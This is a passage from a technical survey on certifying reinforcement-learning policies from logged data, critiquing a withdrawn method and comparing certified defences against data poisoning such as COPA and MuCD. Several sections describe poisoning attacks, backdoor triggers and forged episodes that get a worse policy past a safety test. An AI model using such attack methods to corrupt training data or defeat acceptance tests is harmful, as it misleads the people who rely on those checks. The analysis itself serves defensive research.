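That interval is exact only as the number of independent samples approaches infinity. Dai and colleagues also proved a version for finite samples, in which the chance of error includes the factor 12 × exp(−ξ/18). Even if every other term were zero, 95 per cent confidence would need a ξ of 99, which makes the interval about five times as wide. The other terms grow with the complexity of the functions used for τ and Q, so the interval would be much wider still for neural networks. Dai and colleagues found the finite-sample version conservative and used the first one in their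 experiments.

The theory behind a certificate also assumes that logged steps are independent, although successive steps of one episode are not. It further assumes that the family of functions can represent the target policy's true Q-function. Dai and colleagues show that when it can't, the calculated value may be too high but never too low, so a supposed lower bound may exceed the policy's true value.

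In grid worlds, CoinDICE's intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to the promised one than older methods' intervals did. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, they fell short of the promised rate. The Reacher test used only 25 recorded episodes and compared the intervals with the median output of many networks trained on logged data, not with the return from running the policy, so it could not detect errors that those networks shared.

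### Yao and Du's proposal

Yao and Du described existing defences, including adversarial training and data filtering, as mostly empirical and lacking a rigorous analysis of robustness. They wanted a lower bound on a smoothed policy's return when an attacker may shift every observation by a Euclidean length of up to ε, computed from logs alone. Their algorithm has four stages:

1. Draw a series of Gaussian noise vectors and apply it to the policy's observations.
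2. Run CoinDICE on the resulting noisy policy to get an interval from lᵢ to uᵢ.
3. Repeat this for m series of noise and average the lower ends.
4. Subtract a margin for having sampled only m series.

Leaving out CoinDICE's finite-sample correction, the result is

average of lᵢ − √[Σ(uᵢ − lᵢ)² × ln(1/δ)/(2m²)],

where δ is the accepted chance of error in the last stage. If 20 runs all give the interval from 0.60 to 0.70 and δ is 0.05, the margin is 0.027 and the bound is 0.573. Because m runs take m times as long, the manuscript adds a shortcut for linear models, which averages the m noisy policies first and runs CoinDICE once.

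Yao and Du ran experiments on cart-pole, HalfCheetah and Reacher. They collected logs with several policies, trained a target policy on those logs and computed intervals about as long as those from CROP, which runs the policy. The intervals became shorter as the logs grew.

The only comparison with adversarial training was in cart-pole. It used a second policy, trained on logs in which an attack had altered the observations in a fixed share of records but left the actions, rewards and next states unchanged. This policy had an interval of length 0.0161, compared with 0.0648 for the policy trained on clean logs, and a lower average reward.

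Yao and Du withdrew the manuscript within days, calling its theory and experiments "only partial and incomplete". It should therefore not count as an established method, and its numerical results are not evidence that certifying a policy from logged data works.

### Gaps in the argument

The interval bounds the smoothed policy's return only when nobody attacks it, because none of the four stages uses the attack size ε. An attack could push the return far below the interval without contradicting the proof.

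To account for the attack, Yao and Du use CROP's percentile bound and state that its analysis carries over to logged data. That bound is computed from the returns of individual noisy episodes, sorted from lowest to highest, but each CoinDICE run estimates a mean. Suppose a policy scores 200 from half of all starting positions and 0 from the other half. Every run then gives a mean of about 100, and a sorted list of these means would appear to certify a median of 100 under attack. The actual returns certify no median above 0, because for an attack budget equal to σ the bound depends on the 16th percentile, which is 0.

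The margin in the last stage is also wrong. It is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range over which the policy's value can vary from one noise series to another. The formula instead uses the length of each confidence interval, which measures only how precisely CoinDICE has estimated one value. If half of all noise series gave a value of 0.9 and half gave 0.1, each with a confidence interval of length 0.02, the formula would give a margin of 0.005 for the average of 20 runs. The standard deviation of that average is 0.089. For values between 0 and 1, the correct margin is 0.27.

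All m intervals must also hold at once, the same problem as in CROP's tree search. By the proof's formula, 20 intervals at 95 per cent have a joint confidence of only 36 per cent, and the formula assumes independent errors, although all 20 intervals come from the same logs. Without independence, the only bound on the joint chance of error is the sum of the individual chances, which is 20 × 5 per cent, or 100 per cent, so there is no guarantee. A stricter confidence level for each interval would fix this, but computing a single interval is simpler. The smoothed policy is a single policy with random actions, so one CoinDICE run that draws fresh noise for every action estimates its mean directly.

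In the cart-pole comparison, a short interval means that the estimate of a policy's return is precise, but the return itself can still be low. An agent that always pushes left drops the pole after about nine steps every time, so its return is easy to estimate. Suppose the adversarially trained policy had an interval of length 0.0161 centred on 0.50, and the other policy had one of length 0.0648 centred on 0.90. The lower ends would be 0.492 and 0.868, so the policy with the longer interval would already have the better guarantee before accounting for any attack.

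Yao and Du report interval lengths per step and give cart-pole's mean reward per step as 1.0, which raises another doubt. Every step earns 1, so this average is the same for a policy that keeps the pole up for ten steps and one that keeps it up for 200, unless the calculation counts the steps after a fall as zeros.

### From logs to a valid bound

The mean return is enough for a valid but weak certificate. Dividing an episode's return by the maximum possible return gives a number between 0 and 1, which can be treated as the probability of winning a coin toss at the end of the episode. The overall chance of winning is then the scaled mean, so Kumar's formula for smoothed policies applies to it. If μ is a valid lower bound on the scaled mean without an attack, the scaled mean under an attack with total budget B is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) − B/σ). The lower end of CoinDICE's confidence interval could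 serve as μ if CoinDICE's assumptions held, but the bound would then apply to the discounted return.

A policy with constant returns shows the weakness. Suppose a cart-pole agent always scores exactly 100 out of 200 under noise. Its scaled mean is 0.5, and at B = σ the formula certifies a return of only 32. Ignoring sampling error, a certificate based on the full distribution of returns would be 100, because an event that always happens without an attack also always happens under one.

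Kumar and colleagues obtained that distribution by running the smoothed policy. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) shows how to bound it from logs. For any return x, the method estimates the probability that the target policy's return is at most x by adding the weights of all logged episodes whose return is at most x and dividing by n. The usual inequality for sampled distributions does not apply, because the weights are unequal and may not add up to n. The method therefore computes a confidence interval at each of several chosen returns and divides the permitted chance of error among them. Since the probability cannot fall as x rises, these intervals also bound it between the chosen returns. With 95 per cent confidence, the whole true distribution lies inside the resulting band.

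The valid version of the certificate then follows:

1. Choose σ and estimate the smoothed policy's action probabilities at every logged observation.
2. Weight the logged episodes with these probabilities and compute the band.
3. At each threshold, take the lowest probability of reaching it that the band allows.
4. Apply the shift Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) to each of these probabilities and calculate the area under the result.

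One band covers all thresholds, so using several intervals requires no extra allowance. Suppose the logs give lower bounds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75 on the probabilities that a cart-pole agent in noise reaches returns of 50, 100 and 200. At B = σ the shift reduces these bounds to 0.74, 0.61 and 0.37, and the certified return is 50 × 0.74 + 50 × 0.61 + 100 × 0.37, or about 105. The 10,000 test episodes in the earlier example gave 142.

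Huang and colleagues prove error bounds for the large class of risk measures that change by at most a fixed multiple of the error in the distribution. The attack bound falls outside this class because the shift magnifies errors in p without limit as p approaches 1. Taking the worst distribution in the band avoids this problem for any risk measure.

Estimating rare failures well takes a lot of data. In experiments by Chandak and colleagues, which included a diabetes treatment simulator, bounds on quantities that depend on the tails took more episodes to tighten than bounds on the median. Their bootstrap bounds, computed by resampling the logs, were much tighter but had no guaranteed coverage. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for a safety margin that varies along the return distribution instead of a uniform one.

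### Ways around the long horizon

The band depends on weights that multiply at each step, so with present methods it is practical only for short episodes or target policies close to the logging policy. Huang and colleagues reduce the variance with a doubly robust estimator, which predicts returns with a learned model of the environment and uses the weighted logs to correct the model's errors. In 200-step tests, including one on diabetes treatment, it was more accurate than weighting alone. But its proven error bound covers even the worst possible model and still grows exponentially with the number of steps. The group left open whether density ratios, which avoid this growth when estimating the mean return, could also avoid it when estimating the distribution of returns.

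*Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) fits a model of the return distribution by maximum likelihood, then repeatedly refits it to the logged reward plus the model's own prediction for the next state. The logs have to cover the states and actions that the target policy visits, but not its whole episodes. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) studies fitted methods for tasks with no fixed end. The 2023 paper's guarantee assumes that the fitting succeeds, and an operator who can't run the policy has no direct way to check this.

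Conformal prediction offers a simpler certificate with a single threshold. For policies with discrete actions, *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) produces intervals that contain the return of one new episode with a stated probability, even with limited data. A one-sided interval would give a return L that the smoothed policy reaches with probability 0.95 when there is no attack, and with probability at least 0.74 under an attack with B = σ.

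The 0.95 is an average over all the logs one might have collected, so the true probability for a given set of logs may be lower. The average guarantee of 0.74 still holds, because the shift is a convex function of p, and the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. This guarantee is weaker than the band's, which holds at every threshold for 95 per cent of possible logs.

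Earlier conformal methods multiplied weights over whole episodes too. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu et al., 2025) avoids this by adding a few steps of recorded reward to a return sampled from a learned model. But its coverage guarantee is asymptotic and weakens if the model or the estimated weights are wrong.

All these papers estimate returns without an attacker. The work is usually motivated by risk, such as a treatment that works on average but harms some patients. There still seems to be no published proof or experiment that combines these estimates with smoothing.

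### Which states the logs must cover

An attacker may drive the agent into states that no log contains, such as a ditch that every recorded driver avoided. The certificate doesn't need data from these states. Kumar's theorem holds for every environment, so it allows for the worst possible outcome in the episodes that an attack makes more likely. The only input from the task is the distribution of the noisy policy's returns without an attack. Calculating the attacker's best strategy step by step would require data from the unrecorded states.

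The logs must still cover what the noisy policy does when it isn't under attack, and noise makes that harder. Chandak and colleagues require the logging policy to have a minimum probability of taking any action the target policy might take. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so in any state a smoothed policy has some chance of taking actions it would normally take only in very different states. If doctors never give a certain drug to patients with low blood pressure, the records can't show what happens when a noisy reading leads the policy to prescribe it to one of them.

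The guarantee can still hold despite this gap if the program estimates the success rate by adding up the weights of successful episodes. Suppose 5 per cent of the smoothed policy's episodes include an action that never appears in the logs. The program then misses any successes among that 5 per cent and underestimates the success rate, which is safe. If it instead adds up the weights of failures and subtracts the total from 1, it misses failures and overestimates the success rate. Huang and colleagues show that the two estimates have different variances. When failures are rare, the estimate based on failures is usually more accurate, so the safer estimate tends to need more data.

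Missing 5 per cent of episodes can lower p from 0.95 to 0.90, which reduces the guarantee at B = 2σ from 0.36 to 0.24. Increasing σ tends to widen such gaps, because it moves the policy further from the logged data.

The policy must also run in the same environment that produced the logs. If the return distribution in a new setting differs by at most a known amount at every threshold, Chandak and colleagues subtract that amount from the lower bounds. For a hospital with different patients, someone has to justify that amount using evidence from outside the logs.

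### Altered logs

Everything so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the logged data. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when an attacker alters a few records to make a bad policy look good or a good one look bad. The attacker knows the logs, the target policy and the evaluation method. It estimates how strongly each recorded state influences the final value, then shifts the most influential ones within a size limit.

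Altering 3 to 5 per cent of recorded states produced evaluation errors of more than 340 per cent in a simulation of HIV treatment and 100 per cent in Mountain Car. Random changes caused much smaller errors. The evaluation methods estimated the logging policy from the records, so a shifted state could make a logged action look rare and inflate its weight. Lobo and colleagues limited this inflation by treating every probability below 0.01 as 0.01, but the probability ratios used to compute the weights still multiplied over the episode. Methods that divide by the sum of the weights were usually more resilient, though one of them also had a 100 per cent error in Mountain Car. Trusted records of the logging policy's probabilities would prevent attacks that distort the estimates of those probabilities, but not attacks on the rewards.

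A confidence interval doesn't protect against forged data, because it accounts only for chance. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), attacked a safety test that accepts a new policy only if the lower confidence bound on its return is at least the old policy's return. They added forged episodes that repeat the action with the largest importance ratio at every step and end with the highest possible return. With 1,500 genuine episodes in the data, 49 forged ones were enough to get a worse policy accepted when the test used ordinary importance sampling, and one was enough when the test normalised the weights.

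Their remedy, Panacea, caps the importance weights. The user states the largest possible number of forged episodes, k, and the largest tolerable rise in the bound, and a formula gives the cap from these two numbers and the details of the estimate. For ordinary importance sampling with 1,500 genuine episodes, 95 per cent confidence, k = 50 and a tolerable rise of 0.1, the cap is about 3. Long episodes often have much larger weights, so the cap also discards much of the genuine evidence for a good policy.

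The same correction could protect a certificate against false observations. The operator would cap the weights of successful episodes and subtract 0.1 from each probability before applying the shift. A lower bound of 0.95 on the success rate, estimated from the capped logs, would then become 0.85, and the guarantee at B = σ would drop from 0.74 to 0.51. This guarantee would hold only if k was an upper limit on the number of forgeries, which the operator can't establish from the logs.

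## Certifying the training process against poisoned data

A certificate for a fixed policy holds even if the policy contains a backdoor, as long as the trigger changes the observations by no more than the certificate's budget. It gives no guarantee against larger triggers.

Image triggers easily exceed the usual budgets. A white square of 3 × 3 pixels on a black background has a Euclidean length of √9 = 3, while the best radii for single actions in Freeway are about 2. If the square stays in view for 100 steps, its length over the episode is 3 × √100 = 30.

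A fixed-policy certificate also can't show what policy clean data would have produced. Suppose poisoned records teach a cart-pole agent to react late, so it scores 120 where clean training would have given 190. A certified lower bound of 60 on this agent's score is true, but it describes the damaged policy. Bounding the damage requires a proof about the training procedure that covers every log differing from the actual one by at most a stated number of changes. Such proofs help people who train their own policies, but not buyers of a finished policy, because the supplier may have tampered with the training program.

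### Splitting the log and voting

COPA, the framework of Wu and colleagues, divides the log into parts, trains one policy on each part and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed hash function assigns each trajectory to a part. For Atari games, it adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory, divides by the number of parts and uses the remainder. The assignment depends only on the trajectory, so adding or removing one trajectory changes only one part. If the random seeds are also fixed, the policies trained on the other parts stay the same.

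Suppose 50 policies control a car, and 35 vote to brake, 12 to keep going and 3 to change lanes. An attacker who corrupts 11 parts can move at most 11 votes from braking to keeping going, which leaves braking ahead by 24 to 23. With 12 corrupted parts, braking could lose by 23 to 24. In general, the number of changes an action can tolerate is

(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. A replacement counts as two changes because it can affect two parts, so braking survives 11 additions or removals but only 5 replacements. Wu's group proved that no better formula is possible without knowing more about the learning algorithm.

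The formal definition starts from a clean log, but a defender who has only a possibly poisoned log can still use the result. If the vote on that log tolerates 11 changes and the attacker made at most 11, training on the clean log would have produced the same action.

That doesn't rule out a backdoor. When a trigger is in view, the certified action is the one that cleanly trained policies would choose from the same altered picture, and they might misread it too. Single-step bounds on each policy could close this gap. Suppose they prove that 32 of the 35 votes for braking hold under every trigger up to a certain size. Even if the remaining 18 of the 50 policies all vote for the same alternative, braking still wins by 26 to 24 with six corrupted parts. Wu and colleagues certified behaviour only in a clean test environment and did not try this combination.

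### Votes over several steps

Policies often disagree at the most important moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Breakout. COPA has two variants that also count votes from earlier steps. One adds up the votes over a fixed number of recent steps, and the other chooses the number of steps that gives the largest average vote lead.

In an example with six policies and two actions, the current vote splits 3–3 and action 1 wins the tie, so a single corrupted policy can change the outcome. Over the last seven steps, action 1 leads by 36 votes to 6. Each corrupted policy can switch seven votes and so cut the lead by 14, which means action 1 still wins with two corrupted policies but can lose with three. With the variable window, action 1 is guaranteed to win against only one corrupted policy, because an attacker who corrupts two can make the rule select a window in which action 2 wins.

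The table gives the average number of changes an action tolerated with 50 parts. QR-DQN and C51 are versions of DQN that learn a distribution of returns instead of an average. Highway is the motorway simulation from the CROP tests.

| Game and votes counted | DQN | QR-DQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, current step | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Freeway, last four steps | 17.2 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Freeway, variable window | 16.9 | 17.0 | 17.6 |
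| Breakout, current step | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Breakout, last four steps | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Breakout, variable window | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Highway, current step | 7.2 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Highway, last four steps | 6.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Highway, variable window | 6.3 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

Using old votes helps slightly in Freeway, where the agent moves forward most of the time. It hurts performance in Breakout and Highway, where the right action changes often. With DQN, counting votes from the last four steps cut the average return from 60 to 15 in Breakout and from 29 to 13 in Highway.

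These tolerances are tiny compared with the size of the logs. In Breakout, an action stays the same, on average, when one trajectory out of 209,049 is replaced. With 50 parts, no action can tolerate more than 25 changes, however long the log is. More parts raise this limit (the Freeway average for DQN was 9.9 with 30 parts) but leave each policy less data to learn from.

### From votes to a bound on return

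COPA bounds the return with the same kind of tree search as CROP, but raises the number of permitted changes to the log instead of the size of the perturbation. The environment must again be deterministic and start from a known state.

The search needs a list of the actions an attacker could force at each step. In the braking example, 12 corrupted parts are enough to force the action "keep going", but forcing a lane change takes 17. Comparing actions in pairs can make an attack look easier than it is. If the votes are 24, 24 and 2, with ties going against the third action, that action could beat either leader alone with 12 corrupted parts, but beating both at once takes 16. Wu and colleagues give an exact rule for voting on the current step. For a fixed window of several steps, they proved that finding the exact list is NP-complete, so they use a longer list that may include actions the attacker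 couldn't force. The bound stays valid but may be lower than necessary.

The searches covered 400 steps in Freeway, 75 in Breakout and the full 30 in Highway. With 50 DQN policies voting on the current step, the return without poisoning over these stretches was 4 in Freeway, 2 in Breakout and 28.3 in Highway. The Atari guarantees therefore cover only the first few points of a game.

### Limiting each record's influence with noise

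Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present MuCD, which keeps the log whole and adds noise to the training. It relies on differential privacy, a property that researchers devised to stop trained models from revealing personal data. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two logs D and D′ that differ by one change, and any set S of possible policies,

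P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, unrelated to the size of a perturbation or a chance of error. When both are small, one record can barely affect which policy training produces, so a few poisoned records can't affect it much either.

At each training step, the program picks a random batch of records and computes how each would change the weights. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed length, adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the changes and uses the result to update the weights. The length limit restricts how much a single record can change the weights in that step, and the noise makes the record's contribution hard to distinguish from random variation.

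The definition of a record depends on the attack. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits individual steps after the log is complete, so each edited step counts as one change. In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker interferes during data collection. A false observation at step 10 can then alter every later step, so the whole trajectory counts as one change. For this threat, the program limits the combined effect of all steps in a trajectory.

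The result of noisy training is a random policy, and Liu's group represents it by 50 policies trained with different noise. Let p₁ be the probability that a trained policy prefers the leading action, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Poisoning cannot change the leading action if

e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ) > e^ε × p₂ + δ.

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.17, so the action is safe. The probabilities must be estimated from the 50 policies, which limits what the method can certify. In a game with three actions, even a unanimous vote shows only that p₁ is at least about 0.85, at the 99.9 per cent confidence level Liu and colleagues use.

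For returns between 0 and b, the guarantee is

return after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) × (J − bδ),

where J is the expected return after clean training. Applying the privacy inequality once for each of r changes multiplies ε by r. If one change costs an ε of 0.05, ten changes cost 0.5, and a cart-pole return of 180 out of 200 has a guarantee of about 109 (taking δ as 0.001 for all ten together). Fifty changes leave less than 15.

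For good policies, applying the same privacy property to the points the agent fails to score gives a better bound. An agent trained on clean data misses 20 of the 200 points on average. With ε = 0.5, poisoning can raise this average loss to at most e^0.5 × 20 + 0.2, or about 33, so the guaranteed average return is about 167 instead of 109. Liu's group uses only the weaker bound.

Most of the published results use Rényi differential privacy, which accounts more tightly for the noise added over thousands of training steps. In Freeway with a noise level of 2, the average DQN action tolerated changes to 58.7 trajectories under it, compared with 0.7 under standard differential privacy.

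### How noisy training compares with voting

Liu and colleagues ran COPA with 50 parts on their own logs. The table shows their results for DQN.

| Game and training | Return without poisoning | Transitions tolerated | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, ordinary | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway, noise 1 | 16.9 | 128 | 33 |
| Freeway, noise 2 | 16.6 | 146 | 59 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160 | 102 |
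| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | – | 10 |
| Breakout, ordinary | 385 | – | – |
| Breakout, noise 1 | 367 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, noise 1.5 | 321 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, noise 2 | 268 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 326 | – | 6.6 |

At about the same ordinary return, noisy training tolerates nearly six times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only 7.6 to COPA's 6.6 in Breakout. In both games, MuCD's most stable actions tolerate about four to five times as many changes as COPA's.

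In the paper's headline comparison, on Freeway, MuCD guarantees at least half the return with 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. But these percentages come from logs of very different sizes. MuCD's log had 976 trajectories, so 7.17 per cent is 70 of them. COPA's figure matches the 121,892 trajectories in Wu's original experiment, where 0.008 per cent is about 10. The ratio is therefore about 7 to 1 in number of trajectories, although it is about 900 to 1 in percentages. The bounds also cover different things, since COPA's applies to the opening steps of one deterministic game and MuCD's to the expected return over whole games. Liu's group also counts a replaced trajectory as one change, while Wu's counts it as two.

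MuCD works with random environments and continuous actions, which COPA's search can't handle. On HalfCheetah, ordinary training scored 96.5 and training at noise level 2 scored 87.0. Liu and colleagues then poisoned a tenth of the 2,000 trajectories. Random rewards reduced the return to 79.7, and sign-reversed rewards to 68.5. The certified lower bound was 48.8, so the worst case should lie between that and 68.5. With a fifth of the trajectories poisoned, the range was 23.2 to 61.0.

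The lower ends of these ranges are less certain than they look. The estimate of J comes from 500 episodes, ten from each of 50 policies, but the inequality behind it assumes 500 independent samples. If each policy scored about the same in all ten of its episodes, there would effectively be only 50 independent samples, and the allowance for sampling error would be 28 per cent of the range of returns instead of 9. The published formula also adds this allowance to the estimate, but a lower bound must subtract it.

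Even a correct bound would apply only to the average over all the noise that training might have used, so a single trained policy could do worse than the bound.

### Bounds on the training computation itself

COPA and MuCD both change how the policy learns. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates which weights ordinary training could reach if someone altered the data. Its simplest method applies interval bound propagation to training, keeping a range for every weight and updating that range at each step.

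For example, suppose a weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and a batch of four records has gradients of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. Ordinary training averages these to −0.05 and moves the weight to 0.505. If an attacker can replace one record with anything, the replacement's gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the training program has to clip every gradient, here to between −1 and 1. The average is then highest, at 0.3, if the attacker replaces −0.4 with 1, and lowest, at −0.35, if the attacker replaces 0.2 with −1. The new weight must therefore lie between 0.47 and 0.535.

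At the next step, even the untouched records have uncertain gradients, because the gradients depend on the uncertain weight. The ranges therefore tend to widen as training continues. After training, the program passes an observation through the network using the ranges in place of exact weights. If the same output scores highest for all weights within the ranges, no permitted poisoning could have changed the network's choice for that observation.

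The bounds become even looser with many weights. The program picks the most harmful records separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set of records for all of them. It also lets the attacker use the full number of changes in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get a useful guarantee. The interval method typically adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training, so loose bounds are a bigger obstacle than computing time.

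The certificate covers one training run with the order of records, starting weights and settings all fixed. If the attacker can only change existing records within set limits, the method needs no clipping and certifies an unmodified training program.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solver searches for the most harmful attack while proving an upper limit on the harm any attack can do. When the harm from the worst attack found equals that limit, the result is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the worst case still lies between the two values.

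This precision has so far been possible only for very small models. The experiments used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training records. On a task with 100 records, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. The number of ways to choose which labels to flip grows from about 75 million for five labels to 1.2 billion for six. The looser methods certified an accuracy of zero on all of these tasks.

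Training a typical policy network is far too large a problem for the exact method, which needs roughly one binary variable for each combination of hidden unit, record in a batch and training step. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on batches of 32 for 10,000 steps, would need about 41 million variables.

Neither paper applies its method to reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning, so the bounds could cover it directly. Q-learning is harder, because the target for each update includes the network's estimate of the next state's value. That estimate would also be a range, so the targets would be uncertain as well as the weights. The bounds also assume that the records and their order are fixed, which is no longer true when an agent collects its own data, because a poisoned policy visits different states.

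### What the guarantees cost

Voting and noisy training both need many policies. In Wu's Atari tests, each of the 50 policies processed as many training samples as a single ordinary policy, so training took about 50 times as much computation. Running the policies also takes longer. With the variable window, a Freeway episode of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for one policy. The MuCD experiments also used 50 policies, although these can be trained in parallel or on samples of the log.

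The loss of ordinary return depends on the task. In Wu's tests with DQN, voting on the current step did not measurably reduce return in Highway but reduced it by about 9 per cent in Freeway. In Breakout the average fell from 98 to 60, but the ordinary policy's scores varied so much that this difference is uncertain. On Liu's logs, COPA lowered return by about 17 per cent in both games, as did the noise level with a similar return.

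### Combining filters with the proofs

A filter can make these methods more effective, because the poison it removes doesn't count toward the number of changes they tolerate. Suppose an attacker adds 30 trajectories to a log, and a range check on rewards rejects 25 of them. The remaining five can corrupt at most five parts, so a vote that tolerates 11 changes is safe. The range check applies a fixed rule to each trajectory, so one altered trajectory still changes at most one part, or two if it replaces another. COPA's proof and MuCD's trajectory-level proof therefore remain valid.

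A filter that learns its rule from the whole log can invalidate the certificates. Suppose it drops every trajectory whose return is more than three standard deviations above the average. In a log of 1,000 trajectories with an average return of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the cut-off is 130. One forged trajectory with a return of a million raises the cut-off to about 96,000. Genuine trajectories that the filter used to drop now stay in the log, and they may be spread across all 50 parts, so the one forged trajectory could alter every policy in the vote. A classifier trained on the whole log, as in density-ratio weighting, creates the same problem.

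The proofs still hold for some filters that look at the whole log. For example, if a filter always drops the 100 trajectories with the highest returns, adding or removing one trajectory changes the remaining log by only one trajectory. For other filters, COPA's user can run the filter separately inside each part, where it becomes part of that policy's training, although it then has only a fiftieth of the data to learn from. Training the filter on trusted data from outside the log also works, because the attacker can't influence it.

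The filter also has to match the type of change counted in the proof. Many filters discard a whole trajectory if one step looks wrong. That is safe for a trajectory-level guarantee, but under a transition-level guarantee, one edited step could remove 1,000 transitions when the proof covers only one change.

Abstract Gradient Training assumes a fixed order of records. If a filter removes one record and the rest move up to fill the gap, every later batch changes. The program therefore has to leave the gap empty and calculate the ranges for an attacker who can remove records as well as alter them.
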